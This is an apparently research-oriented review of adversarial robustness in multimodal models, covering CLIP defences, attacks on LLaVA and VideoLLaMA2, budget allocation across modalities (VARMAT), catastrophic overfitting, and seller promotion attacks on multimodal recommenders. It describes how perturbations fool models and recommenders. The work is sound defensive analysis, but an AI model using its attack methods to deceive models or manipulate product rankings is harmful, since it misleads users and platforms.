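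*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduces TRAG, which lets an image's embedding move from its original position during training but penalises some directions more than others. It finds the important directions by making small changes to the input of CLIP's text encoder and measuring how the text embedding moves. It never trains on altered captions, and the text encoder stays fixed.

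Cui and colleagues nevertheless tested how well TRAG and other image-only defences withstand attacks that alter the text. They trained CLIP on CC3M, a large collection of image-caption pairs from the web, and tested text retrieval on Flickr30K. Each score below is the average of how often a correct caption ranked first and how often one ranked in the top ten.

| Image-only defence | Text attack | Separate attack on both | Co-Attack |
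|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 41.85% | 26.05% | 51.65% |
| FARE | 53.15% | 33.50% | 55.35% |
| QT-AFT | 51.45% | 33.80% | 58.85% |
| TRAG | 54.20% | 35.40% | 61.80% |

Better image-only training helps when an attacker alters both inputs. TRAG beats TeCoA by 9 points under the separate attack, about the same as MAT's advantage over its image-only baseline on Flickr30K. The two gains are not directly comparable because the training data and scores differ. Cui and colleagues did not include MMCoA or MAT, so it is unclear how much training on altered text would add to the best image-only methods.

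Co-Attack does less damage than the separate attack to every defence in the table, and less than the text attack alone. The separate attack changes each input to lower its cosine similarity to the other, while Co-Attack uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between embeddings. This difference in objective seems to have mattered more than any benefit from coordination. The separate attack is the natural choice for the variant missing from MAT's experiments, and its results here suggest that it would be a strong attack to train against.

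### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models such as LLaVA usually take their image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, so a more robust encoder can protect them too. Cui and colleagues put several hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without further training and attacked only the images. On COCO captioning, under the stronger of two attacks, LLaVA's CIDEr score was 40.4 with TeCoA's encoder, 70.1 with FARE's and 73.5 with TRAG's.

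Other teams apply adversarial training for longer or to more parts of the system. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes ΔCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on adversarial images from the start instead of in a short phase at the end. The paper reports that this avoids the large drop in clean performance caused by brief adversarial fine-tuning, and that models built on ΔCLIP, such as LLaVA, also become more robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that encoders with large-scale adversarial training did better than those hardened by lighter fine-tuning. Adversarially training the whole multimodal model brought further gains on top of those from a robust encoder. Both papers deal with perturbed images, so they don't show whether such models also need training on perturbed text.

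*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) perturbs both modalities, but one at a time. The goal is a model that ignores whichever input a question does not need, such as a misleading sentence next to a picture or an irrelevant picture next to a written question. During training, a PGD-like attack changes only the embeddings of the irrelevant input. Coordinating changes to both inputs would work against this goal, since the model should still rely on the relevant one.

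The benefit of the adversarial step depends on the model. On Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs, distracting text lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B to 57.4%. Training on ordinary distractions raised this to 98.6%, and adding the adversarial changes made no difference. For InstructBLIP-7B, training on ordinary distractions raised accuracy from 17.5% to 56.1%, and adding the adversarial changes raised it to 85.2%. Training with a penalty for giving different answers with and without the distraction raised accuracy to 98.4% without any adversarial changes.

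The adversarial changes were more useful for distractions absent from training. When Cai and colleagues added stray text from scanned documents to photographs of food, InstructBLIP-7B scored 56.5% after training on ordinary distractions alone and 85.9% after training on both ordinary distractions and adversarial changes. These tests measure resistance to irrelevant material, not to gradient-based searches for the most damaging input.

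## Should a perturbation budget be divided by each modality's vulnerability?

An attacker with a single perturbation budget for several modalities does the most damage by concentrating it on the modality to which the model is most sensitive. However, in the most direct test, training on attacks that divide the budget this way made models less robust than training with an equal split. Dividing the budget by vulnerability coordinates the size of each modality's perturbation, whereas Co-Attack and MAT coordinate its direction.

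The test comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who designed VARMAT (vulnerability-aware robust multimodal adversarial training) for classifiers that combine modalities such as video, sound and text.

### Where a shared budget does the most damage

VARMAT perturbs features, the numbers that a modality's encoder passes to the rest of the model, so the same attack works for video, sound, text or tables of measurements. For modality $m$, the largest allowed change is $w_m\lambda\|x_m\|$. Here $\|x_m\|$ is the length of the feature vector, $\lambda$ is the attack strength, and $w_m$ is the modality's share of the budget. The shares add up to 1. One step along each modality's gradient then raises the loss by approximately

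$$\Delta L \approx \lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|\nabla_m L\|\,\|x_m\|$$

A modality's vulnerability is the product $\|\nabla_m L\|\,\|x_m\|$. It is high when the loss is steep in that modality's features or when the features are large. Feature size matters because the budget is a percentage of it.

Suppose the video has a vulnerability of 3 and the sound has 1. Splitting the budget equally raises the loss by 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, in units of $\lambda$. Splitting it in proportion to vulnerability, with 0.75 for the video and 0.25 for the sound, raises the loss by 2.5. Giving the whole budget to the video raises it by 3.

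So even by this formula, the strongest attack gives the whole budget to video rather than dividing it proportionally, because moving any budget from sound to video increases the loss. Proportional shares would be optimal if the squares of the shares had to sum to 1, which is equivalent to a single $\ell_2$ limit on all the features together, with each modality's change measured relative to the length of its features. In the example, shares of 0.95 for video and 0.32 for sound would then raise the loss by 3.16, compared with 3 for video alone and 2.83 for equal shares.

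Some attackers have no shared budget to divide. Someone who uploads a video clip can change the picture as much as viewers will tolerate and the sound as much as listeners will tolerate, and changing one does not reduce how much they can change the other. With a full budget for each modality, the loss in the example rises by 3 + 1 = 4.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues control how concentrated the attack is with a softmax. If $p_m$ is a modality's proportional share, its final share is

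$$w_m=\frac{e^{p_m/T}}{\sum_k e^{p_k/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ near zero puts the whole budget on the most vulnerable modality, and a very high one divides it equally. The tests use $T = 0.5$, which gives the video in the example 73% of the budget and raises the loss by 2.46. With three modalities, this temperature never gives one more than 79%, so the attack in the tests is milder than the strongest the formula allows.

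### VARMAT's penalty

VARMAT does not reallocate the budget during training. It divides the budget equally, runs a one-step attack on all the modalities, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_m L\|$$

The program computes these gradients at the clean input. A small attack does less damage to a model with smaller gradients, however the attacker divides the budget among the modalities, so the designer does not need to guess the division in advance.

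The penalty leaves out the feature lengths because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues worried that a model could lower the full product by shrinking its features toward zero, which would make them less informative. But a model can also lower a gradient-only penalty without becoming more robust. If an encoder doubles its features and the next layer halves its weights, the predictions stay the same and the gradient halves, but the attack budget doubles along with the features.

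The penalty also targets vulnerable modalities less than the method's name suggests. Every modality has the same coefficient $\beta$, and lowering any modality's gradient norm by 0.1 reduces the penalty by the same amount, even though modalities with larger norms contribute more to the total. If the norms were squared, the same reduction would lower the penalty more for modalities with larger norms.

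### Results on video, sound and text

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested VARMAT on HighMMT, a transformer built to handle many kinds of input. They used three datasets: CMU-MOSEI, for recognising sentiment from video, sound and text; UR-FUNNY, for recognising humour from the same three modalities; and AVMNIST, for recognising digits from images and sound. They trained with an attack strength of 0.01 and tested with strengths of 0.2 and 0.5. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

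Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added VARMAT to four methods of fast adversarial training, which replace PGD with a single step to save time. FGSM-RS starts each step from a random perturbation. FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO use information from earlier epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives robust accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under PGD at strength 0.5. It includes variants they trained to test the design.

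| Training method | Equal split, no penalty | VARMAT | Penalty on most vulnerable modality only | Reallocated attack | Attack on video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76% | 68.49% | 62.63% | 35.54% | 51.88% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77% | 68.58% | 66.79% | 17.51% | 59.96% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79% | 67.46% | 65.15% | 52.14% | 62.76% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73% | 65.58% | 63.45% | 26.60% | 64.98% |

The penalty raises robust accuracy for all four methods, by 12.7 points for FGSM-RS and by 4 to 5 points for the others. Clean accuracy changes by at most about a point. Penalising only the currently most vulnerable modality also helps, but always less than penalising all of them. This is evidence for reducing every modality's gradient rather than treating the modalities differently.

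On UR-FUNNY, the gains under the same attack range from 7.8 to 18.3 points. On AVMNIST, the undefended model scored 0.12%. The best result with VARMAT was 11.08%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

Dividing the budget according to vulnerability made the test attack stronger. On CMU-MOSEI at strength 0.5, switching from an equal split to the reallocated attack lowered the accuracy of the model trained with FGSM-PCO from 61.73% to 53.63%. For FGSM-RS, the difference was only 0.6 points. After training with VARMAT, the difference was 7.4 points for FGSM-PCO and 3.6 for FGSM-RS. VARMAT's penalty made models more robust to both attacks but did not reliably remove the advantage of reallocating the budget. In tests on single modalities, robustness improved most in the most vulnerable ones.

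A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the test attacks were 20 and 50 times as strong as the training attack, whereas adversarial training normally uses the budget that the model will face. An attack of strength 0.01 divided equally among three modalities changes each one's features by about a third of a percent. The baselines may have done poorly at 0.5 because they trained on such small changes. If so, training on a stronger equal-split attack might have helped as much as the penalty. The experiment cannot rule this out because all the methods trained at 0.01.

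Perturbing features also does not show how the model would perform against an attacker who alters the clip itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran PGD on the inputs at strength 0.1, allowing values outside the normal range. VARMAT scored 9.58% with FGSM-RS and between 39% and 54% with the other three methods. They did not report scores for the equal-split baselines, so it is unknown how much VARMAT helps against this attack, if at all.

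The same test showed that high robustness to feature attacks can be misleading. With FGSM-RS, penalising the full product of gradient and feature length gave 75.83% under the feature attack, better than VARMAT, but only 7.15% under the input attack. With FGSM-PCO, it gave 72.80% and 2.76%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on the reallocated attack lowered robust accuracy for all four methods, including from 55.76% to 35.54% for FGSM-RS and from 63.77% to 17.51% for FGSM-EP. By the first-order formula, this attack was stronger than the equal split, so training on a stronger attack doesn't always produce a more robust model.

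In single-step adversarial training on images, too large a step can eliminate robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested them with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 0.00% when each training perturbation started from zero and 44.01% when it started from a random point. With the random start, increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.06%. Increasing it to 16/255, which always pushes the perturbation to the edge of the budget, reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%, although clean accuracy was 86.05%.

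Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a training run in which accuracy under PGD collapsed around epoch 13, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) explains that FGSM works only if the loss is nearly linear around the input. The failure is linked to a sudden increase in curvature, which makes the single step ineffective and results in a form of gradient masking.

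Researchers have found many ways to prevent the collapse, including random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and perturbations carried over from earlier training (*SORA*, 2026). *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same network. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. This matched PGD training with averaged weights and took less than half the training time.

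Some methods used with VARMAT did less well. FGSM-RS averaged 43.1% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a single run can be misleading. FGSM-PCO scored 55.0% under ten-step PGD but 48.5% under AutoAttack. VARMAT's tests used only FGSM and PGD, and its penalty is designed to shrink gradients, so a black-box attack would help establish how much of the improvement is gradient masking. On CMU-MOSEI, PGD damages VARMAT-trained models slightly more than FGSM does, so they don't show the most obvious sign of gradient masking.

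### Why did training on the reallocated attack fail?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues blame a conflict with fast adversarial training. Recent fast methods reuse information from earlier epochs to keep training stable, but reallocating the budget can change each modality's share from one epoch to the next. A perturbation computed when most of the budget went to video is then a poor starting point when more of it goes to sound.

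This explanation is incomplete, because the size of the loss isn't determined by whether a method uses information from earlier epochs. The paper describes FGSM-RS as the only one of the four methods that uses no such information, yet FGSM-RS lost 20 points from reallocation. FGSM-MEP, which does use it, lost only 12.

The paper's pseudocode complicates this test because it draws a random starting point for FGSM-RS only in the first epoch, then continues from old perturbations. In the original version by Wong and colleagues, every training example gets a new random start. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, FGSM-RS also carried information forward, and its failure is compatible with the proposed conflict. But carrying perturbations forward is not harmful in itself. When Wong and colleagues started each perturbation from the previous batch's perturbation, robust accuracy was 42.37%,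 only slightly lower than with random starts.

The variant that attacks only the video gives the explanation some support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues identified video as the most vulnerable modality by attacking an undefended model, then attacked only video throughout training. This scored 11 to 42 points higher than the reallocated attack, although it concentrated the budget even more. Changing how the budget is divided during training therefore seems to do more harm than concentrating the budget. But compared with an equal split, attacking only video scored 3 points higher for FGSM-PCO and slightly lower for the other three methods.

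A changing target does not always cause problems either. Kim and Ghosh's car detector became more robust with a changing target, but it trained on random noise, so there were no adversarial perturbations to carry forward.

Catastrophic overfitting is another possible cause. Reallocation gives the most vulnerable modality a larger step, and Wong and colleagues found that a larger step can trigger a collapse. High FGSM accuracy alongside low PGD accuracy would point to overfitting, but the ablation reports only PGD accuracy. The team also kept the version of each model that did best under PGD during validation, so the reported scores may come from just before a collapse. However, catastrophic overfitting usually appears with budgets larger than the training strength of 0.01 used here.

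Training and testing may also be mismatched. The ablation tests every model with an equal-split attack, so it doesn't measure how well a model trained to protect its most vulnerable modality resists an attack concentrated there. To separate these causes, researchers could fix the budget shares once, use new random starts for every example, and test the models with both kinds of attack.

### Vulnerability in audio-visual models

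Research on audio-visual models shows how much a modality's measured vulnerability depends on the model and the budget. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, trained a classifier on a video frame and six seconds of sound. They used the $\ell_\infty$ norm to limit the change to each pixel and each sound sample. On Kinetics-Sounds, PGD reduced accuracy from 72.42% to 6.22% when it altered only the sound, to 1.90% when it altered only the picture, and to 0.77% when it altered both.

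Here the picture is slightly more vulnerable. In the classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on the same dataset, with a different network and an $\ell_2$ limit, the sound was far more vulnerable. Neither result shows that sound or picture is more vulnerable in general, so a designer would have to measure vulnerability again for each model and budget.

In Tian and Xu's PGD test, attacking the image alone left so little accuracy that a coordinated attack could hardly have reduced it further. Their FGSM attack on both modalities left more, with 15.38% accuracy on MIT-MUSIC, a collection of instrument recordings. But a single FGSM step from the clean input perturbs each modality as if the other were unchanged. These tests therefore measure the damage from altering both modalities but provide little evidence about the effect of coordinating the changes.

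Combining sound with picture can also make a classifier easier to attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, a picture-only model kept 18.72% accuracy under FGSM, while the audio-visual model kept 8.09% when the attack altered both inputs. On MIT-MUSIC, the audio-visual model did better, with 15.38% against the picture-only model's 11.54%. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes attacks that disrupt the answers of three newer audio-video-language models by perturbing only the sound.

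Tian and Xu compared five ways of fusing sound and picture, and suggest that more interaction between the modalities may make a model less robust. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Under FGSM on both inputs, joining the two feature vectors end to end gave 15.38% accuracy on MIT-MUSIC, and adding them gave 3.85%. But with a linear layer on top, both designs add a score from the sound to a score from the picture, so neither has more interaction. A "gated" version of the joined design, in which each modality's features scale the other's, does have interaction and scored 13.46%. Joining the vectors more likely helps because the final layer can give each modality its own weights. The test set has only 104 videos, however, so the difference between 13.46% and 15.38% is two videos.

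### Protecting the weaker modality

Tian and Xu's defence adds the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features to the training loss, without adversarial training, so that the model learns to keep the features apart. When the model classifies a clip, it also rebuilds each feature vector from a few clean examples stored in memory, to remove some of the perturbation. On MIT-MUSIC, with FGSM applied to both inputs, the added loss term raised accuracy from 15.38% to 36.54%, the memory alone raised it to 20.19%, and the two together raised it to 42.31%.

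Surprisingly, training the features to be more similar also raised accuracy, to 31.73%. The choice between similar and dissimilar features mattered mainly when the attack altered only the sound. In that case, accuracy was 70.19% with dissimilar features and 52.88% with similar ones. Under a stronger iterative attack on both inputs, accuracy with the full defence was only 18.27%.

A model can also reduce its vulnerability to attacks on one modality by ignoring that modality. Tian and Xu tested an existing defence called PCL and found that it relied almost entirely on the picture. On Kinetics-Sounds, PCL had 19.97% accuracy under the stronger attack on both inputs, twice the accuracy of Tian and Xu's own defence. But its clean accuracy was 64.50%, lower than the 66.08% of a model without sound. They therefore score defences on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The same caution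 applies to any method that tries to equalise vulnerabilities, because a modality that contributes nothing has a vulnerability of zero.

Yang and colleagues' method, CRMT, changes how the model uses its modalities. It first trains the modality that separates the classes less clearly, widening its margin between them. It then adjusts the weight of each modality's score to increase the size of the smallest perturbation that could change the answer. The table shows accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds under $\ell_2$ PGD, with a budget of 0.5 for the attack on both inputs and 1.0 for each attack on a single input.

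| Training | Clean | Attack on both | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT without adversarial examples | 75.8% | 46.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% |
| CRMT with adversarial examples | 76.2% | 60.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% |

When both inputs are attacked, CRMT without adversarial examples comes within 4 points of ordinary adversarial training, and combining the two adds almost 10 points to adversarial training alone. This gain depends on the data, and on two other video datasets it was only about half a point under the same attack.

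These results may also help explain why VARMAT's variant failed. Yang and colleagues use a single $\ell_2$ limit, under which an attack automatically divides the budget among modalities in proportion to their gradient norms. If their training attack used the same limit, then adversarial training with a budget divided this way raised accuracy by 24 points. Reallocation would then be harmless in principle, and VARMAT's variant would have failed because of how the team combined it with single-step training.

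### Coupling sound and picture through misalignment

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, return to the direction of the changes. Their misalignment attack raises the classification loss while lowering the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features:

$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\; L(a+\delta_a,\,v+\delta_v)-\mu\,\cos\big(f_a(a+\delta_a),\,f_v(v+\delta_v)\big)$$

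This is explicitly coupled perturbation. The added term was chosen after a comparison of four existing attacks, in which those that transferred better to other models also left the features less similar. That is a correlation across four attacks, and an attack that moves the features further might both transfer better and leave them less similar.

The misalignment attack nevertheless transferred well, succeeding on 93.7% of MIT-MUSIC examples on average across eight models, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier attack. A second attack, which targets features that stay constant over time, reached 95.2%, and the two together reached 97.1%. The coupling term therefore added about 2 points to the second attack's success rate. The combined attack also succeeded against VideoLLaMA2, a language model that takes video and sound as input, on 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for the best earlier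 attack.

Timing is another way to coordinate the changes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues computed gradients on copies of a clip with some moments masked out. This improved transfer by up to 3.8 points when they masked the sound, 9.3 when they masked the picture and 13.8 when they masked both, which is close to the sum of the separate gains. Masking the same moments in both modalities, rather than different ones, made a difference of at most 1.5 points.

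Their training method uses the combined attack, including the misalignment term. To save time, it divides each clip into segments, computes one perturbation per segment from a sample of its frames, and applies it to the whole segment. It also increases the difficulty of training in cycles by masking more of the clip, switching off more of the fusion layer and using more attack steps. On Kinetics-Sounds, the resulting models were on average 2.28 points more robust than models trained with CRMT and adversarial examples.

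The test used the same combined attack that the new method trains on, which probably favours it over the other defences. The paper's ablations also suggest that some of the improvement comes from masking rather than misalignment. On one model, masking a constant 20% of the clip and of the model's parameters improved standard adversarial training by 3.8 points, and varying that share during training added as much as 1.4 points more. No ablation compares models trained with and without the misalignment term, so the paper doesn't measure how much coupling contributes to the defence.

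## Why would image and text perturbations conflict in a recommender?

Xian and colleagues argue that image and text perturbations conflict in a recommender because the users who respond most to a product's altered picture differ from those who respond most to its altered description. Their measurements partly support this difference between users, more for one model than for the other. But the perturbations may not conflict even if the users differ, since an attacker may gain by influencing some users with the picture and others with the text. Their proposed correction also relies on a cosine that can change while the recommender's behaviour stays the same.

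### How multimodal recommenders rank products

A recommender scores each pair of a user and an item, and shows each user the highest-scoring items. Many recommenders learn a vector for every user and every item from past purchases or clicks, and use the dot product of the two vectors as the score. This works poorly for items that few people have bought. In the Amazon baby-product data that Xian and colleagues use, 19,445 users and 7,037 products have only 160,792 recorded interactions, about one for every 850 possible pairs. Multimodal recommenders therefore also use each product's picture and description.

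VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), from 2016, originally used only the picture. Xian and colleagues add the description by joining the vectors end to end, so the score of item $i$ for user $u$ has the form

$$r_{u,i}=p_u\cdot q_i+h^v_u\cdot(E_v v_i)+h^t_u\cdot(E_t t_i)$$

Here $v_i$ and $t_i$ are features that fixed, pretrained networks extract from the picture and the description. The matrices $E_v$ and $E_t$ convert them into shorter vectors. The vector $q_i$ is learned for the item itself, and $p_u$, $h^v_u$ and $h^t_u$ describe the user's tastes. The picture and the description contribute separately to the total, as in late fusion.

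MMGCN (2019) builds a separate graph for each modality, linking users to the items they have interacted with. Each layer mixes a user's or item's vector with those of its neighbours, and the model then combines the results from all the modalities. Altering a product's picture can therefore change the product's vector and those of its past buyers.

Both models learn from the Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) loss, which compares an item $i_+$ that the user has interacted with and an item $i_-$ that the user has not:

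$$L_{\text{BPR}}=-\ln\sigma\big(r_{u,i_+}-r_{u,i_-}\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first item's lead over the second grows.

### Promotion attacks

Sellers have a motive to tamper with a recommender. In an older kind of attack, called shilling, they create fake accounts whose activity favours a product. Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AUV-Fusion* that fake accounts are costly and may be detected by their behaviour, whereas online shops let sellers upload any picture. A promotion attack alters a product's picture or text so that the recommender shows the product to more people.

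AUV-Fusion is a promotion attack. It learns users' tastes from part of the interaction data and uses them to change the compressed image code inside an image generator, which then draws the altered product picture. The attack perturbs only the image, although Ling and colleagues describe it as "cross-modal". The interaction data guide the perturbation, much as a caption guides the image attack in Co-Attack.

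Attacks also differ in when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts the data that the recommender learns from, while an evasion attack alters a product after training. Xian and colleagues study evasion. Their attacker wants product $i$ to enter the top 50 for as many users as possible, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\sigma\big(y_{u,i}-y_{u,50}\big)$$

where $y_{u,i}$ is the product's score for user $u$, $y_{u,50}$ is the score of that user's fiftieth-ranked item, and $N$ is the number of users in the sum. The sigmoid is a smooth substitute for counting a hit, meaning a user whose top 50 includes the product. It makes gradients usable, but its value also rises when a product gets closer to a user's top 50 without entering it.

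The seller has to choose one picture and one description for all users, whereas in an attack on a classifier, each altered input has to fool the model only once.

### What earlier work perturbed

*Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) introduced AMR, which applies adversarial training to a slightly simplified VBPR. AMR perturbs only the image. It alters the extracted features rather than the pixels, because training the large image network on sparse purchase data could cause overfitting, and computing gradients through it would take much longer.

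For each training example, AMR moves the image features of both items by the full $\ell_2$ budget along the gradient that raises the BPR loss. It then updates the recommender to lower the combined loss on the clean and perturbed features. On Amazon's data for women's products, a perturbation of size 0.1 lowered VBPR's ranking quality by 30.4% and AMR's by 5.3%. AMR also improved recommendations on clean inputs. On a Pinterest dataset, for example, the share of test images that reached the top ten rose from 18.3% to 20.3%.

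In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing* (2023), Shang, Gao and colleagues perturbed both image and text features in five recommenders, including VBPR and MMGCN. They took one gradient step in each modality on the same BPR loss, limited to 5% of each feature vector's length. On the baby-products data, MMGCN's recall, the share of relevant products it placed in the top 20, fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. A version of MMGCN without images still had a recall of 4.2% when they attacked its text, so adding images made the model easier to attack.

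Shang and colleagues attribute this weakness to "modality imbalance". In one case, the attack reduced the image's contribution to a correct product's score from 2.299 to 0.145, but the text's contribution only from 2.227 to 1.590. The text still favoured the correct product, but not by enough to make up for the image. Like VARMAT, this explains the weakness by how vulnerable each modality is, and it does not require the two perturbations to conflict. Which modality is more vulnerable also depends on the model. Shang and colleagues describe images as more sensitive on the baby-products data, but their text-only VBPR did worse under attack than their image-only VBPR on the same data.

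Xian and colleagues write that research on adversarial robustness has focused mainly on recommenders with one modality. They do not discuss the work of Shang and colleagues, who had already attacked two of the same models through both modalities. Xian and colleagues newly propose that image and text perturbations can work against each other.

### The argument for a mismatch

Xian and colleagues start from the sum over users. Each user $u$ contributes a gradient $g^v_u$ for the image and $g^t_u$ for the text, and the attack follows the totals

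$$G^v=\sum_u g^v_u,\qquad G^t=\sum_u g^t_u$$

To find out which users determine each total, they define a user's directional contribution in modality $m$ as

$$c^m_u=\cos\big(g^m_u,\,G^m\big)\cdot\frac{\|g^m_u\|}{\sum_{u'}\|g^m_{u'}\|}$$

A user contributes a lot if their gradient is long compared with other users' and points in nearly the same direction as the total. Suppose an item has two users, with image gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The total is $(3,1)$, and the contributions are 0.71 and 0.08, so the first user dominates.

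The users with the largest contributions for the image form the group $U_v$, and those with the largest for the text form $U_t$. Xian and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity of the two groups, which is the number of users in both divided by the number in at least one. For 100 unpopular items in each of three Amazon datasets, they found averages between 0.262 and 0.575.

They conclude that the image perturbation works for one set of users and the text perturbation for another, so the combination works well for neither. They call this "cross-modal gradient mismatch". If this mismatch weakens the attack, adversarial training with that attack does not prepare the model for the worst case.

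For further evidence, Xian and colleagues attacked VBPR with FGSM in both modalities, but summed the objective over only one of the dominant groups. The table shows their reported average share of users who had the target product in their top 50.

| Users included in the attack's objective | Baby products | Sports | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.667% | 0.025% | 0.036% |
| All selected users | 3.865% | 6.547% | 1.335% |
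| Users who dominate the image gradient | 4.057% | 6.690% | 1.486% |
| Users who dominate the text gradient | 4.162% | 6.932% | 1.483% |

Concentrating on either group raised the hit rate by a relative 2% to 11%, so an attacker can do slightly better than by following the gradient of the full sum.

### How different are the two groups?

The Jaccard similarity understates how much the groups overlap. If two groups of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members. For VBPR on baby products, a similarity of 0.557 means that about 72% of the users who dominate the image gradient also dominate the text gradient.

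| Model and dataset | Average Jaccard similarity | Approximate share of members in common |
|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 0.557 | 72% |
| VBPR, sports | 0.575 | 73% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.522 | 69% |
| MMGCN, baby products | 0.292 | 45% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.262 | 42% |
| MMGCN, clothing | 0.411 | 58% |

On VBPR, most of the users who are most susceptible to image perturbations are also among the most susceptible to text perturbations. Xian and colleagues' claim that these users are "rarely the same" fits MMGCN better, especially on baby products, where the similarity between the two groups was below 0.1 for 31 of the 100 items.

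The figures also need a baseline. If an experimenter picked two groups at random, each containing a fraction $p$ of the users, they would have a fraction $p^2$ of all users in common and $2p-p^2$ in at least one group. Their Jaccard similarity would be about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.05 if each group contains a tenth of the users, and 0.33 if each contains half. Xian and colleagues do not report the size of their groups, so readers cannot tell how far the measured overlap is from chance. VBPR's groups would each have to contain about 70% of the users to overlap no more than random ones. If "dominant" users are a small minority, the same figures show strong agreement between the modalities.

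The sigmoid should produce some agreement, because it is steepest when a product is just about to enter a user's top 50 and nearly flat when the product is far away. Its slope multiplies both the user's image gradient and text gradient, so users who are close to a hit tend to rank highly in both groups.

### Different users do not have to conflict

It may not be a problem even if the two groups of users have no members in common. The sum of many users' gradients is still the gradient of the summed objective, whichever users contribute most. With separate budgets, the angle between $G^v$ and $G^t$ also makes no difference for small changes. Dominance by different users could weaken the attack only if the changes are larger or the objective is a poor proxy for the number of hits.

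Different users can dominate the image and text gradients. Suppose a product scores 2.5 below each user's fiftieth-ranked item for users A and B. The attacker can use the picture to add 2 to A's score or 1 to B's, and the text to add 1 to A's score or 2 to B's. In this simplified case, A dominates the image gradient and B dominates the text gradient, so the two groups of dominant users do not overlap.

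If the attacker follows these gradients, A gains 2 from the picture and B gains 2 from the text. Both remain 0.5 short of the top 50, so there are no hits. If the attacker aims both changes at A, A gains 3 and the product enters A's top 50. Here the mismatch that Xian and colleagues describe is real. But if both users start only 1.5 short, following the gradients gets the product into both users' top 50, while aiming both changes at A gets it into only A's. The groups are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from their overlap whether targeting different users helps or harms the attacker.

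Part of the problem comes from the smooth objective. When both users start 2.5 short, its value is 0.38 if the attacker splits the changes between them and 0.35 if both changes target A, but only targeting A produces a hit. An attack could therefore maximise this objective and still get fewer hits than possible. A closer approximation to the hit count would address this without comparing image and text gradients.

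An attack that takes many steps can also change how much weight each user gets. When A moves from 2.5 short of a hit to 0.5 short, the sigmoid's slope for A rises from 0.07 to 0.24. If the early image steps bring A closer to a hit, A's weight in the next text gradient grows, and the text perturbation may begin to help A too. Xian and colleagues used FGSM for the experiment with user groups, and its single step cannot shift the weights this way.

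That experiment has another possible explanation that involves only one modality. The dominant users are partly those who respond strongly and are close to a hit. Leaving out the others might improve an attack on the picture alone, for the same reason that a political campaign concentrates on voters it can persuade. Two further tests would separate the explanations:

- Alter only the image, and compare an attack that targets everyone with one that targets $U_v$. If this produces the same gain, the gain does not come from resolving a conflict between image and text.
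- Target $U_v$ with the image and $U_t$ with the text. If serving different users is harmful, this should do worse than targeting a single group with both.

A more direct measure of conflict would be the change in each user's score after perturbing only the image and after perturbing only the text. The perturbations conflict if the image perturbation lowers the scores of users whose scores the text perturbation raises. Xian and colleagues' directional contributions rank users within each modality, so they do not measure this.

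### UAT-MC

The designer of a defence does not know which product a seller will promote. Xian and colleagues' defence, UAT-MC (untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination), therefore treats every item as a possible target and trains on whichever items come up in the ordinary training data.

Training starts from a recommender that has already learned from clean data. It then repeats these steps:

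1. Draw a user, an item $i_+$ that the user has interacted with, and an item $i_-$ that the user has not.
2. Compute the BPR loss $L'_{\text{BPR}}$ with the current perturbations added to both items' image and text embeddings.
3. Compute the gradients $\Gamma$ of this loss with respect to the perturbations, and from them the alignment term
$$L_{\text{align}}=\cos\big(\Gamma_{v_+},\Gamma_{t_+}\big)+\cos\big(\Gamma_{v_-},\Gamma_{t_-}\big)$$
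4. In the max phase, set each perturbation to its full $\ell_2$ budget, in the direction that most increases $L'_{\text{BPR}}+\alpha L_{\text{align}}$.
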